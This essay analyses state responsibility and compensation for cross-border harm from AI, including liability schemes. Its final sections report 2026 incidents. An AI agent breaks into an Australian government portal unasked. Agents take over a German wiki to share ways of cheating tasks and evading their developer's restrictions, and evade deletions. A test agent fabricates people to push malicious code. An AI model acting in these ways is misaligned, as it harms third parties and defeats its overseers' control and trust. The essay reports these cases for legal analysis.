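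The International Law Commission (2026) took up obligations erga omnes on 30 July 2026 and appointed the Japanese jurist Masahiko Asada to lead the work. In his 2025 proposal for the topic, *Identification and legal consequences of obligations erga omnes in international law*, Asada wanted the Commission to look for criteria instead of drawing up a full list of these obligations. He warned that uncertainty about which obligations qualify could destabilise international relations. He also left open whether a third state may proceed if the injured state has waived its claim, which is B's situation if it has decided to keep quiet. The Commission's related project on peremptory norms, the rules that states cannot contract out of, ran from 2015 to 2022, so an answer may take years.

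### No case without consent

The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, however serious the breach. In 2006 it dismissed the Congo's claims against Rwanda, which included allegations of genocide, because Rwanda had not consented. Asada cites this decision and others from 1995 and 2024 as confirming that an obligation erga omnes does not give the Court jurisdiction.

A state may consent in advance to the Court hearing any case brought by another state that has done the same. Fewer than half of the UN's members have done so, and neither the United States nor China is among them. The United States ended its general acceptance in 1986, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's claim about the contras. In 1972 the government in Beijing refused to recognise the acceptance its Nationalist predecessor gave in 1946. France, Mistral's home state, withdrew its acceptance in 1974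 during a dispute about nuclear tests. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, still accepts the Court's jurisdiction, with exceptions.

B therefore cannot sue the United States or China over a failure to supervise AI unless the defendant agrees to the case or a treaty provides for it. Winning would not guarantee payment. Albania settled the Corfu Channel debt only in the 1990s. A state can ask the UN Security Council to enforce a judgment, but the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the Nicaragua judgment, and China has a veto too.

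### Negotiation and arbitration

States would probably settle most claims of this kind by negotiation, which can begin the day after the attack and need not establish who broke the law. A might agree, without admitting fault, to pay for the repairs and let B's experts see certain test results.

If the talks fail, the two governments can still create a tribunal for the dispute, as the United States agreed to do in the *Alabama* and Trail smelter disputes. Arbitration would suit AI in some ways, since the parties could hold hearings in private and choose arbitrators who understand the technology. They could ask for a supervisory regime as well as money. But A would have to agree to the questions put to the tribunal, so it could keep out the most awkward ones.

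Britain refused to arbitrate over the *Alabama* in 1865 but agreed in 1871, partly because it feared that a neutral country might build raiders for its enemies in a future war. A government that hosts AI laboratories could accept arbitration for a similar reason, because a model from another country might one day attack its own hospitals.

### Clauses in other treaties

Some treaties allow one party to take another to court over matters the treaty covers. Jackson and Paddeu think these clauses are probably why states usually base claims in the common interest on treaties rather than customary law.

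Few of these clauses suit AI. One of the better ones is in the 1971 Montreal Convention on the safety of civil aviation, which requires states to try to prevent certain offences, including dangerous interference with air navigation facilities. If a criminal used a model from the United States to disrupt B's air traffic control, B might be able to take the United States to the ICJ. In 1998 the Court held that it could hear a Libyan claim against the United States under the same convention. China rejected the clause when it joined. The convention would also be of little use if an escaped system did the damage by itself, because the offences require a person to act intentionally.

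The Biological Weapons Convention contains no such clause. It allows a party to complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members can veto any action. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Even if B finds a treaty with a usable clause, the court can normally rule only on breaches of that treaty, so B could not add a general complaint about AI supervision.

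### Asking for an advisory opinion

The UN General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on a legal question without the consent of the states that host AI developers, and no state can veto the request. Vanuatu led the campaign for a request on climate change, which the Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2023. The court gave its opinion 28 months later.

The General Assembly might ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on what international law requires of states to prevent serious harm abroad from AI developed in their territory. It should not ask whether State A broke the law in the hospital case, because the Court can decline a request that would settle a dispute between two states without their consent. In its climate opinion, the Court declined to identify individual states that owed reparation or calculate how much they owed.

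An opinion would answer several of B's hardest questions, including whether the duty extends beyond the environment. But the judges might hold that it doesn't, or describe due diligence so generally that every government could claim to comply. B would then be worse off than it is now, when the point is at least arguable. The Court would also have to rely on the evidence before it about a technology that could change a great deal in 28 months.

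An advisory opinion is not binding, but governments sometimes act on one they disliked. In 2019 the ICJ advised that Britain should end its administration of the Chagos Islands as rapidly as possible. Britain at first rejected the opinion, then in 2025 signed a treaty to transfer sovereignty over the islands to Mauritius.

### When B may use countermeasures

If no court can hear the case, B may consider acting on its own. It can always take steps that are unfriendly but lawful, which lawyers call retorsion. B could recall its ambassador, end a voluntary aid programme or stop buying A's AI services, provided no treaty forbids it. These steps are lawful even if B is wrong about A's breach.

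A countermeasure is an act that would normally breach B's obligations to A, but that B may take in response to A's own wrongful act. Articles 49 to 54 of the 2001 State Responsibility Articles set out the rules. Suppose B has a treaty that lets A's airlines land at its airports, and B wants to suspend it until A starts inspecting the laboratory.

A must actually have committed a wrongful act, and B's purpose must be to make A comply, not to punish it. Before suspending flights, B must call on A to stop the breach and repair the damage, notify A of its decision, and offer to negotiate. B can skip the notice only for urgent steps to preserve its rights, such as freezing money that A is about to withdraw from B's banks. If A has ended the breach and a court that can bind both states has the case, B may not suspend flights unless A obstructs the proceedings.

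The suspension must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the seriousness of the breach and the rights involved. In the 1970s, France refused to let Pan Am switch to a smaller aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast to Paris. In response, the United States moved to suspend all Air France flights to Los Angeles. This would have cost Air France more than the refusal cost Pan Am, but the arbitrators did not find it clearly disproportionate because an important principle of air transport policy was at stake. By contrast, the ICJ held in 1997 that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

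As far as possible, B must choose measures that it can reverse. It can quickly restore landing rights, for example. Breaking into the laboratory's servers and deleting the only copy of the model would be much harder to justify, because B could not undo the damage. It would be harder still if the servers were in C, because a countermeasure against A does not excuse a breach of C's rights. B may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with the inviolability of A's diplomats.

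If the model was still attacking hospitals, B might have a separate defence of necessity for an emergency intrusion, but only where the intrusion was the sole way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger.

States other than B are in a weaker position. The International Law Commission found in 2001 that the law on countermeasures by uninjured states was uncertain. Asada considers the question so contentious that he proposed leaving it out of the new project. Uninjured states would therefore be safer limiting themselves to retorsion.

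### Why failed supervision is a weak basis for them

A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. If a tribunal later finds that A had taken reasonable care, B will have broken the air treaty without justification, even if it made an honest mistake, and may owe A compensation.

That risk is unusually high here. B would have to be right that the duty covers AI, that the attack violated its rights, that A knew or should have known of the danger, and that A's supervision was inadequate. Suppose B's lawyers gave it a 70% chance on each point. If the four were independent, B would have only a 24% chance of being right on all of them. The figures are invented and the points are not fully independent, but moderate doubts about each point can still combine into serious doubt about the whole claim. A would also hold most of the evidence on the last two points.

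If B complains that A supervised poorly, B does not have to prove that A ordered the attack, but the complaint raises other difficult questions, especially what a careful government would have done.

If B acted before any damage occurred, it would also have trouble showing that its response was proportionate. Article 51 compares the countermeasure with "the injury suffered", and B would not yet have suffered much.

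B would have a stronger case for countermeasures if it had sent A the address of a server that was attacking the hospital, and A had the power to disconnect the server but refused. The breach would be easier to prove, and B could end its countermeasures as soon as A acted. Even then, if B were a small country, cutting off flights or trade might hurt it more than A. The Commission recognised that inequality between states makes countermeasures easier to abuse.

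### The claim as leverage

No court can hear B's claim against the United States or China without that state's consent, and B would be unwise to enforce the claim by itself. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that the claim is worth much, though governments often settle claims before a court rules on them.

States can settle a claim before the ICJ rules on its merits. Nauru sued Australia over phosphate mining, and the Court agreed in 1992 to hear the case. Australia settled the next year for 107 million Australian dollars. Ecuador sued Colombia in 2008, alleging that herbicide sprayed on coca fields was drifting across the border. Colombia settled in 2013, shortly before the hearings. It paid $15 million and agreed to a no-spray zone along the border, a joint commission to check for drift, and continuing exchanges of information.

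Ecuador's settlement with Colombia is close to what B would want from A. It changed how Colombia ran a dangerous activity and let Ecuador help check the results, although no judge had ruled on whether Colombia had been careless.

The ICJ already had jurisdiction over Nauru's claim, and Ecuador had treaty clauses to rely on. B would have neither advantage against the main AI powers. The *Alabama* claim is the better precedent for B because the United States had no court to go to either. Years of diplomatic pressure, together with Britain's worries about its own shipping, brought about the arbitration. B could try the same approach with a documented claim and the support of other governments, particularly if A was also worried about models from abroad. If A had no such worry and little need of B's cooperation, the claim would probably achieve nothing.

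## Compensation when harm occurs despite due care

State B's claims so far have depended on some failure by state A. But A may have done everything a careful government would do, with its regulator testing the laboratory's model, ordering repairs, checking them and telling B about the remaining risk. If six months later the model gets into B's power grid by a route no tester had thought of, and patients die in the blackout, A owes B no reparation, however many people died, because it has broken no rule.

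In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state that had met its own obligations was not liable for damage by a mining company it sponsored, and had no residual liability for what the company failed to pay. The chamber accepted that this could leave some losses that nobody had to cover. Pemmaraju notes that the chamber thought a trust fund might be useful for those losses.

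The gap is likely to matter for AI. The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) note that harm may occur even if a state has done its duty, because the precautions prove inadequate or because nobody could have identified the risk when the state authorised the activity. Both could easily happen with a model whose abilities its own developer doesn't fully understand.

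### Why the Commission split the subject

Robert Quentin-Baxter, who first led the Commission's work on harm from lawful activities, wrote in 1982 that "an innocent victim should not be left to bear loss or injury". Deciding who should pay instead was harder. His successor, Julio Barboza, at first wanted the state of origin to pay whether or not it had been careless. Opponents answered that the activities were lawful. Developing countries also had in mind the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, where the American company Union Carbide controlled the plant. They objected that a host government might not control a multinational's factory or have any way to learn how dangerous it was.

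By 1996 Barboza had proposed that the state be responsible for its own lack of due diligence and the operator be liable for the damage even if it had done nothing wrong. This division largely survives today. A small state with one foreign-owned data centre could still invoke the developing countries' objection, but the objection would be much weaker coming from the United States or China.

The Commission separated prevention from compensation in 1992 and later decided to finish prevention first. According to Pemmaraju, most governments that commented in 1997 wanted the work on compensation to continue, but the Czech Republic, Japan and the United Kingdom preferred to drop it. The Commission completed the articles on prevention in 2001 and the principles on the allocation of loss in 2006. The UN General Assembly took note of the principles in its resolution *Allocation of loss in the case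 of transboundary harm* of 4 December 2006.

An earlier draft by the International Law Commission said only that the victim should not have to bear "the entire loss". The Commission's 2006 principles call for "prompt and adequate compensation". According to the commentary, compensation can be adequate even if it doesn't cover the full loss, as long as it is not arbitrary or grossly disproportionate to the damage.

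### What the 2006 principles propose

The full text in the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) has eight principles. The fourth contains most of the scheme. For the blackout, it would ask A to do the following:

1. Make the laboratory, or another suitable person or body, liable without proof of fault.
2. Require whoever is liable to hold insurance, a bond or another financial guarantee.
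3. Where appropriate, make the AI industry set up a national fund.
4. Ensure that more money is available if all this does not provide adequate compensation.

State A does not necessarily have to pay compensation itself. Its main job is to make sure, before an accident happens, that someone can pay. The commentary also leaves open how much of the loss the state should bear.

Victims in B could recover for deaths, injuries, damaged property and the economic losses that follow from these, as well as the cost of reasonable emergency measures. Under principle 6, A should give them remedies in its courts that are as prompt and effective as those its own citizens have, and access to relevant information. Such access would help a hospital that could not otherwise obtain the laboratory's test records.

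Prompt compensation is hard to achieve in this field. The litigation over the *Amoco Cadiz*, an oil tanker that polluted the French coast in 1978, took 13 years. In the United States, the Superfund law lets the government clean up a contaminated site first and recover the cost from the polluter later. Under a similar rule for AI, hospitals could receive money within weeks, and the dispute over who ultimately bears the cost could be settled afterwards.

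B cannot insist on any of this, because the Commission wrote the principles as a non-binding declaration and did not try to establish which parts were already customary international law. Some writers think states have a customary duty to ensure compensation. But in 2004 an arbitral tribunal deciding a dispute between France and the Netherlands over pollution of the Rhine did not consider the polluter-pays principle part of general international law. The 2006 principles also have the same scope as the 2001 Prevention Articles, including the requirement that the harm arise through an activity's physical consequences.

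### Who operates a model?

The principles define the operator as whoever commands or controls the activity when the accident happens. If a laboratory runs a model on its own servers and the model escapes, the laboratory is clearly the operator. A government that ran the laboratory itself could also be an operator, and would then be liable without proof of fault.

The definition works badly for a model whose weights the laboratory has published. A criminal who downloads the model and uses it to attack the grid probably controls the activity at that moment, and he is unlikely to be insured. However, the principles allow a state to make someone else liable. According to the commentary, the aim is to choose the party with the most effective control of the risk or the ability to pay. In the oil treaties, for example, the shipowner is liable even if someone else has chartered the ship. A state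 could similarly make the developer liable for certain kinds of misuse.

There is a strong case for liability without fault here. The Commission thought it unjust to make victims prove negligence in a complex industry that closely guards how it operates, and AI development fits that description fairly well. But victims would still have to prove that the model caused the damage, so liability without fault would not help a hospital that cannot tell which model attacked it.

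Strict liability need not apply to every developer. The Commission saw a better case for requiring fault when an activity is not inherently dangerous but may still cause significant harm. A legislature could therefore apply strict liability only to models that tests show are capable of acts such as shutting down a power station.

### When the state itself pays: space objects

The Commission found that governments had themselves accepted liability essentially only for activities in outer space. Under the 1972 space liability convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the ground, so the injured state does not have to show that anyone was careless. After the satellite Cosmos 954 crashed in Canada, the Canadian government sought compensation and received a payment.

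Under a similar treaty for AI, B would have to prove only its damage and the connection to a model from A. B would avoid most of the arguments about what A knew, what it tested and how well it supervised the laboratory. B would also claim compensation from A rather than from a company that might be bankrupt by then.

Deciding which state has "launched" a model is difficult. It could be the state where the laboratory trained it, where the servers are, or where a user modified it. The treaty would have to choose. The place of training is probably the simplest choice for a model used more or less as released, but it is less fair if a company in another state has removed the safeguards.

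State A would also object that its taxpayers should not insure a private firm. It could cover part of the cost by charging its laboratories a fee or by recovering the money from the laboratory responsible. But the few governments that host leading developers would take on a large potential liability and get little in return, unless they also feared harm from one another's models.

### When the operator pays first: nuclear power

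Under the nuclear conventions, a reactor's operator is liable without proof of fault, and victims must claim against that operator. The operator must have financial cover, and public money supplements it. According to Tran, the Paris Convention of 1960 and its supporting Brussels convention provide at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million at national level and €300 million from the participating states together. The Vienna Convention of 1963 lets each state set its own ceiling on liability.

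The table applies the three Paris figures, which add up to €1.5 billion, to two invented AI disasters.

| Who pays | Blackout costing €900 million | Pandemic costing €100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's insurance | €700 million | €700 million |
| Host state | €200 million | €500 million |
| All participating states | nothing | €300 million |
| Victims | nothing | €98.5 billion |

This system works well for the blackout, because everyone knows in advance whom to claim against and the victims do not depend on a single company's solvency. But it would cover only 1.5% of the damage from the pandemic.

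The nuclear system has other limits. Claims generally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened, so B's hospitals would have to sue in A. Property claims under the Paris Convention generally expire after ten years, while later protocols allow thirty years for personal injury. Until a joint protocol of 1988 linked the Paris and Vienna systems, an accident in a country that belonged to one did not automatically create liability for damage in a country that belonged to the other. China belongs to neither, according to Tran, and its absence would leave a much more serious gap in an AI treaty.

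Making one party liable for everything also has a moral drawback. Germany and Austria contested the rule during the drafting of the Paris Convention, and Tran describes the concern that it shields other people whose negligence contributed to an accident. If an AI treaty made only the developer liable, a supplier of faulty security software might also escape liability. The treaty could reduce this problem by letting the developer recover money from the supplier after paying the victims.

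### Proposals for AI

Tran compares nuclear liability with several other schemes and concludes that AI will probably need a combination: liability without fault, common compensation funds, a rule about who claims are brought against, and risk-sharing between states. Tran chooses not to design an institution because governments are unlikely to agree on one while they compete over the technology. The paper is therefore more useful as a comparison of these parts than as a plan for combining them.

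During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people for vaccine injuries regardless of who was at fault, including in war zones and in countries with weak courts. They also let manufacturers deliver vaccines quickly without facing a different lawsuit in every country. An AI fund could use the same approach for victims in states with little insurance and few lawyers.

But governments had a public reason to support vaccines, whereas private companies develop most AI for profit. Tran warns that public compensation might let firms keep the profits while everyone else bears the losses, and sees a better case for it when a government develops or deploys the AI itself or benefits directly from it. Tran also suggests that a slow government response to AI incidents may be less catastrophic than a slow response to a pandemic, though this is hard to accept if an AI model helps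 someone cause a pandemic.

It is also unclear which firm should be liable. A reactor operator is usually a large company, but the business that offers an AI service may be a start-up using someone else's model. If the law directed every claim to the start-up, it would often be unable to compensate the victims. For catastrophic harm, the original developer seems the better choice, though it would reasonably want an exception if a customer had deliberately made the model dangerous.

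In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose that an American federal body certify developers that properly document their risks and precautions. The law would cap liability for certified developers but not for careless ones. The proposal is modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped liability for American nuclear accidents. They say the predictable limit encouraged companies to build reactors.

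The proposal would give developers a reason to keep records that regulators and courts could use. It does less for victims of accidents that happen despite good precautions, because the cap would limit their claims against the developer. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the harm could exceed the cap. They also rely heavily on American negligence law, under which a victim must prove a lack of care. To cover such accidents, their certificate would have to come with liability without fault and a fund for losses above the cap, both open to victims abroad.

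The two papers also describe the nuclear rule on attacks by outsiders differently. Kierans and colleagues say that operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate. According to Tran, no nuclear convention exempts the operator if terrorists or other attackers cause the accident. The difference would matter if a criminal defeated a developer's reasonable safeguards, because the developer might owe nothing under the first version but would still have to pay under Tran's.

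### Harms too large to insure

Insurers need some idea of how often a loss will occur and how large it might be. Tran reports that insurers in the Lloyd's of London market and elsewhere have begun to cover financial losses from AI errors such as false statements by chatbots. These losses have identifiable victims and calculable amounts. An insurer has no comparable basis for pricing an engineered pandemic, and one such event could ruin every company that had covered it.

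Reinsurance, in which insurers insure one another, would help pay for the damage from a large blackout, as would catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. An industry fund could add more. If laboratories paid in €1 billion a year, it would hold €10 billion after ten years, ignoring interest. That would cover several blackouts but only a tenth of the cost of the pandemic in the table.

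Above that level, only governments could provide much more, and the Commission's principle that A should find additional money sets no amount. Several states might share the cost, but they would first have to agree which accidents qualified. Countries with small AI industries would ask why they should pay for accidents in California or Beijing. Contributions based on each country's share of advanced AI development would be fairer than equal ones, although governments might argue about how to measure those shares.

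Even unlimited compensation cannot repair every harm. It can rebuild a hospital and support a patient's family, but it cannot bring the patient back, and it is useless against extinction. For the worst risks, a compensation fund can supplement prevention but not replace it.

### Does paying for harm weaken prevention?

An insured laboratory may take more risks because someone else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. The Commission saw a similar danger in liability caps, warning that a low limit could become "a licence to pollute". It also wrote that liability without fault may not always improve safety, though people generally assume it does.

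A calculation with invented figures shows how a cap on liability can weaken the incentive to invest in safety. A laboratory has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a pandemic that does €100 billion of damage, so the expected damage is €100 million a year. A better safety system would halve the risk and cost €10 million a year. Society should want it, since it would prevent €50 million of expected damage a year. But if the laboratory has to pay only the first €700 million, the system reduces its expected bill by just €350,000 a year, so the laboratory would have no financial reason to buy it.

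Removing the cap would strengthen the laboratory's incentive, but only up to the value of its assets. An insurer could help by inspecting the laboratory and charging higher premiums for poor safety, but it too would care only about the part of the loss it covered. Because these market incentives are limited, State A must still require the better system by law.

Public funding would give A a good reason to require the safety system. If A had to pay everything above €700 million, the system would reduce the expected cost to its treasury by nearly €50 million a year. This incentive is probably weaker in practice, because a government facing an election in two years may ignore a disaster that has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. It would be stronger if A had to set money aside every year and could contribute less as its laboratories became safer.

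The moral hazard objection is a good argument against low liability caps and free public insurance, but a much weaker one against compensation itself. Without a compensation scheme, the laboratory would often pay nothing for an accident abroad if nobody could prove it was at fault. Liability without fault also gives the laboratory a reason to take precautions that the regulator has not thought of, because satisfying the regulator would be no defence.

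A compensation scheme must also not excuse A from its duty of prevention. The Commission said expressly that the operator's liability does not release the state from that duty, and that the 2006 principles do not affect claims against a state that has breached it. Even after B's hospitals took the laboratory's insurance money, B could therefore still demand that A supervise the laboratory properly if it later emerged that A had not.

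## The 2026 AI intrusions tested against the duty

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, an American company, broke into an Australian government website while researching public spending on medicine. Nobody had told it to break in, and it did little damage. The intrusion is nevertheless the closest real case to state B's claim, because a private laboratory's model acted across a border and the victim was a government.

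### From access to notice

The website was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where researchers looked up totals such as spending on subsidised drugs. The agent was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it found a way round the portal's blocks, retrieved public and non-public files, and left a small test file on the server.

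The dates below are in eastern Australian time and come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which summarises documents a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past test and training runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. |
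| 11 September | Agency staff see the email. |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, rate its impact as low, inform Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident. |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it. |

Some early reports, including National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*, date the access to 18 July. The correct date is probably 18 June, the American date, which Albanese gave in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026).

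OpenAI therefore took nearly eight weeks to discover the intrusion and another four to report it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

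### An American firm, not an American act

No evidence has emerged that the US government ordered the research or the break-in, so Australia could not treat the agent's conduct as an act of the United States. Australia would have to complain about how the United States supervised OpenAI.

Jurisdiction would be the easiest element to prove. OpenAI is an American company, and the security team that dealt with Australian officials is in San Francisco. The United States could have regulated how the company tested the agent, even if the agent ran on servers abroad.

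### Little harm, and no obvious right

Australia would find it much harder to prove harm. The 2001 Prevention Articles require physical consequences, and copying files has none. The agent took aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". A court that required serious harm would probably reject the claim on that ground.

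The Corfu Channel rule does not obviously require a minimum amount of damage, but Australia would have to name a right that the intrusion violated, most naturally its sovereignty. The international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem discusses violations of sovereignty in *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. She draws on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert group's guide to cyber law, which lists two ways one state can violate another's sovereignty. It can infringe the other state's territorial integrity, or it can interfere with or take over inherently governmental functions.

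Neither fits the Medicare intrusion well. The manual treats causing physical damage on another state's territory as a violation of its sovereignty, but reports that its experts disagreed about operations that break nothing. Paying health benefits is plausibly a government function, but the agent did not interrupt any payments, and the portal went offline only because Australian officials switched it off.

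There is also some doubt about whether the sovereignty rule exists online, a debate van Benthem deliberately leaves aside. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) attributes this doubt to states' conflicting interests, since a firm rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but also restricts its own cyber operations abroad. Governments regularly copy each other's files in secret, and few say that remote spying is always unlawful. If an American spy agency had read the same statistics, Australia might not have had a legal claim. It is hard to see how the United States could then be responsible for failing to stop a company from reading them by accident.

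The right would be much clearer if the agent had stopped Medicare from paying doctors for a week.

### What Washington could have known in June

Australia would also have to show what US officials knew, or ought to have known, before 19 June. There is no sign that they knew about this agent. OpenAI itself did not, and Information Age's timeline mentions no US official up to 19 September.

This would be a serious problem under Australia's own account of the law. In its 2017 cyber strategy, Australia said that a state should take reasonable steps to end a wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to stop it. If constructive knowledge is enough, Australia's case improves only slightly. The general danger was well known. President Trump signed his order on AI security that month, and on 23 June, four days after the intrusion, Australia's spy agency co-signed a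 joint warning about AI-powered attacks, according to Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026).

However, such warnings mostly bring to mind criminals who use AI as a tool, whereas the Medicare agent had an innocent task and no human attacker behind it. Anthropic's models had already breached three organisations since April, but the company disclosed this only on 30 July. OpenAI agents did not attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, until July. So in June a regulator could have imagined an agent breaking in by itself, but would have had no public example of it.

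Australia could reply that the United States lacked examples because it did not require companies to look for them. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by reviewing its old records after the Hugging Face attack, and a government could have ordered such reviews earlier. This is a good argument for a duty to monitor laboratories, but no court has yet recognised such a duty. I think Australia would probably lose on the question of knowledge as of June.

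### A gap in the American rules

If Australia got past that point, the United States would find its supervision hard to defend. The voluntary federal system was designed for models that developers are about to release, and this model was internal. California's reporting law probably did not apply either, because it mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

The United States has a criminal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the act requires intent, and according to several law firms cited by The Indian Express, no court has decided how to find intent when a program breaks in without a person's instruction. A law that deters human hackers may therefore do little to make a company control its AI agents.

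Some of the missing precautions were quite ordinary. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for improper internet use. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that this let the company tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. OpenAI was able to introduce the monitoring within weeks, so it was probably feasible in June too. That does not prove that a careful government would have thought to require it then, because OpenAI adopted it in response to what had gone wrong.

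### A warning from whom?

OpenAI should have told Australia sooner, as Kwon admitted. Whether the United States also owed a warning depends on when its officials found out, and nothing public establishes that OpenAI informed them before it emailed Services Australia. The rules on emergency warnings also fit poorly because the intrusion was over by the time of that email, although the weakness in the portal stayed open until 15 September.

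Australia's better complaint is that no American rule required OpenAI to report the incident quickly to anyone. With such a rule, US officials could have known in August and contacted Australia's signals intelligence agency, with which they already work closely. Instead, the email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed it for about 36 hours. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

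An earlier warning would have shortened the time in which someone else might have exploited the same weakness. There is no evidence that anyone did, so the delay probably caused Australia little measurable loss.

### Australia blamed OpenAI

As of early December 2026, neither Australia's government nor its parliamentary inquiry appears to have publicly accused the United States of breaching international law. Albanese said he had expressed "extreme concern" to Altman. The inquiry's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and her committee questioned company executives. When it emerged that agents had also got into American government websites, Albanese said it was up to OpenAI to explain, according to FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing*. He treated the news as further proof that countries needed to control AI together. Australia had joined more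 than 20 countries in calling for global standards, while Trump, in his speech at the United Nations, attacked the idea of slowing AI down.

The government's legal response was aimed at companies too. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published recommendations did not themselves create a duty to report or set a starting date. The government also plans legislation in 2027 and a regulator that can evaluate models independently. It did not release the review's findings, so any criticism of the United States in them is not public.

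Another recommendation was to consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. It would apply if a company's model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. This is close to due diligence, but Australia would impose it on the developer rather than on the developer's home state. The offence could be more useful to Australia than a claim against the United States, because Australia can write and enforce it itself. But an Australian regulator would struggle to inspect a model that a company tests only in California.

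Australia's silence about the United States is weak evidence on whether the duty exists. Silence can help show what states accept as law, but only if the circumstances called for a reaction, and a minor intrusion by an ally's company hardly called for one. Australia also had political reasons for caution, since Washington had already criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes.

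If Australia had brought a claim, it could have asked the United States to acknowledge the failure and promise that American developers would report foreign intrusions within a fixed time. Compensation would have been small. Australia might have claimed the cost of investigating and moving the data, but the portal was an old system that probably needed replacing anyway. Under article 39 of the 2001 State Responsibility Articles, a court must also consider any negligence by the injured state that contributed to its loss. No court could have heard the case without American consent. A direct contact point between the two governments for AI incidents would have been a more realistic request, and probably worth more to Australia than compensation.

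### Fifteen thousand edits to a German wiki

The Medicare agent had finished before anyone could have warned the United States about it, but another group of OpenAI's agents continued for weeks. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* reports that from late May they made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and turned it into a message board for sharing ways to cheat on tasks and get round OpenAI's restrictions. In August, outside researchers worked out what had happened, and they published their findings on 4 September.

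Germany's claim of harm is even weaker than Australia's. DseWiki is a private site that anyone may edit, so it is hard to say which right of the German state the agents violated. But the case is a better test of notice. The site's moderator began deleting the agents' pages in June. Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026) reports that the agents made backup pages, and that one of them warned the others about the deletions on 19 June, the day of the Medicare intrusion in Australia.

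If the moderator had told the German authorities, and Germany had sent the United States the addresses from which the edits came, an American official could have found the right company with one telephone call, because about half of the accounts had names suggesting a link with OpenAI. The United States would then have known of a specific, ongoing activity and would have needed a good reason to do nothing. The UN experts' voluntary norm would also have applied if the activity was wrongful.

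The moderator may have thought he was dealing with ordinary spam. A victim that sees only strange edits cannot give useful notice, but the company with the agents' records can. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI knew of the incident for weeks before the researchers published, yet the company said nothing publicly. If governments rely on victims to give notice, they will never hear of many incidents like this one.

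One unexplained intrusion might be an accident that no regulator could have expected. But after several by the same company's agents in a few months, a regulator that has heard about them ought to ask how the company tests its agents.

### Britain's own tests

In the third case, a government body was using the agents itself. Between 25 and 28 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a fictional cybersecurity challenge and deliberately let them use the internet. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not approved, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. In the worst incident, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found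 no real-world harm.

AISI is part of the British government, so B would not face its usual difficulty about private conduct. Britain could not defend itself by saying that the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Under article 7 of the 2001 State Responsibility Articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs and officials even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. An agent is neither an official nor a person, and nobody has settled whether article 7 applies to it directly. But Britain would probably be responsible on a simpler ground, because its officials chose to connect the agents to the internet with some safety filters switched off.

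A claim requires a breach as well as attribution, and the argument for a breach would fail here. If the maintainer lived in Japan, for example, Japan would have to show that a rejected piece of code in a private project had breached an obligation Britain owed it. Japan would have a much better case if the maintainer had accepted the code and it had spread into the Japanese tax office, provided that the sovereignty rule exists, which Britain has denied.

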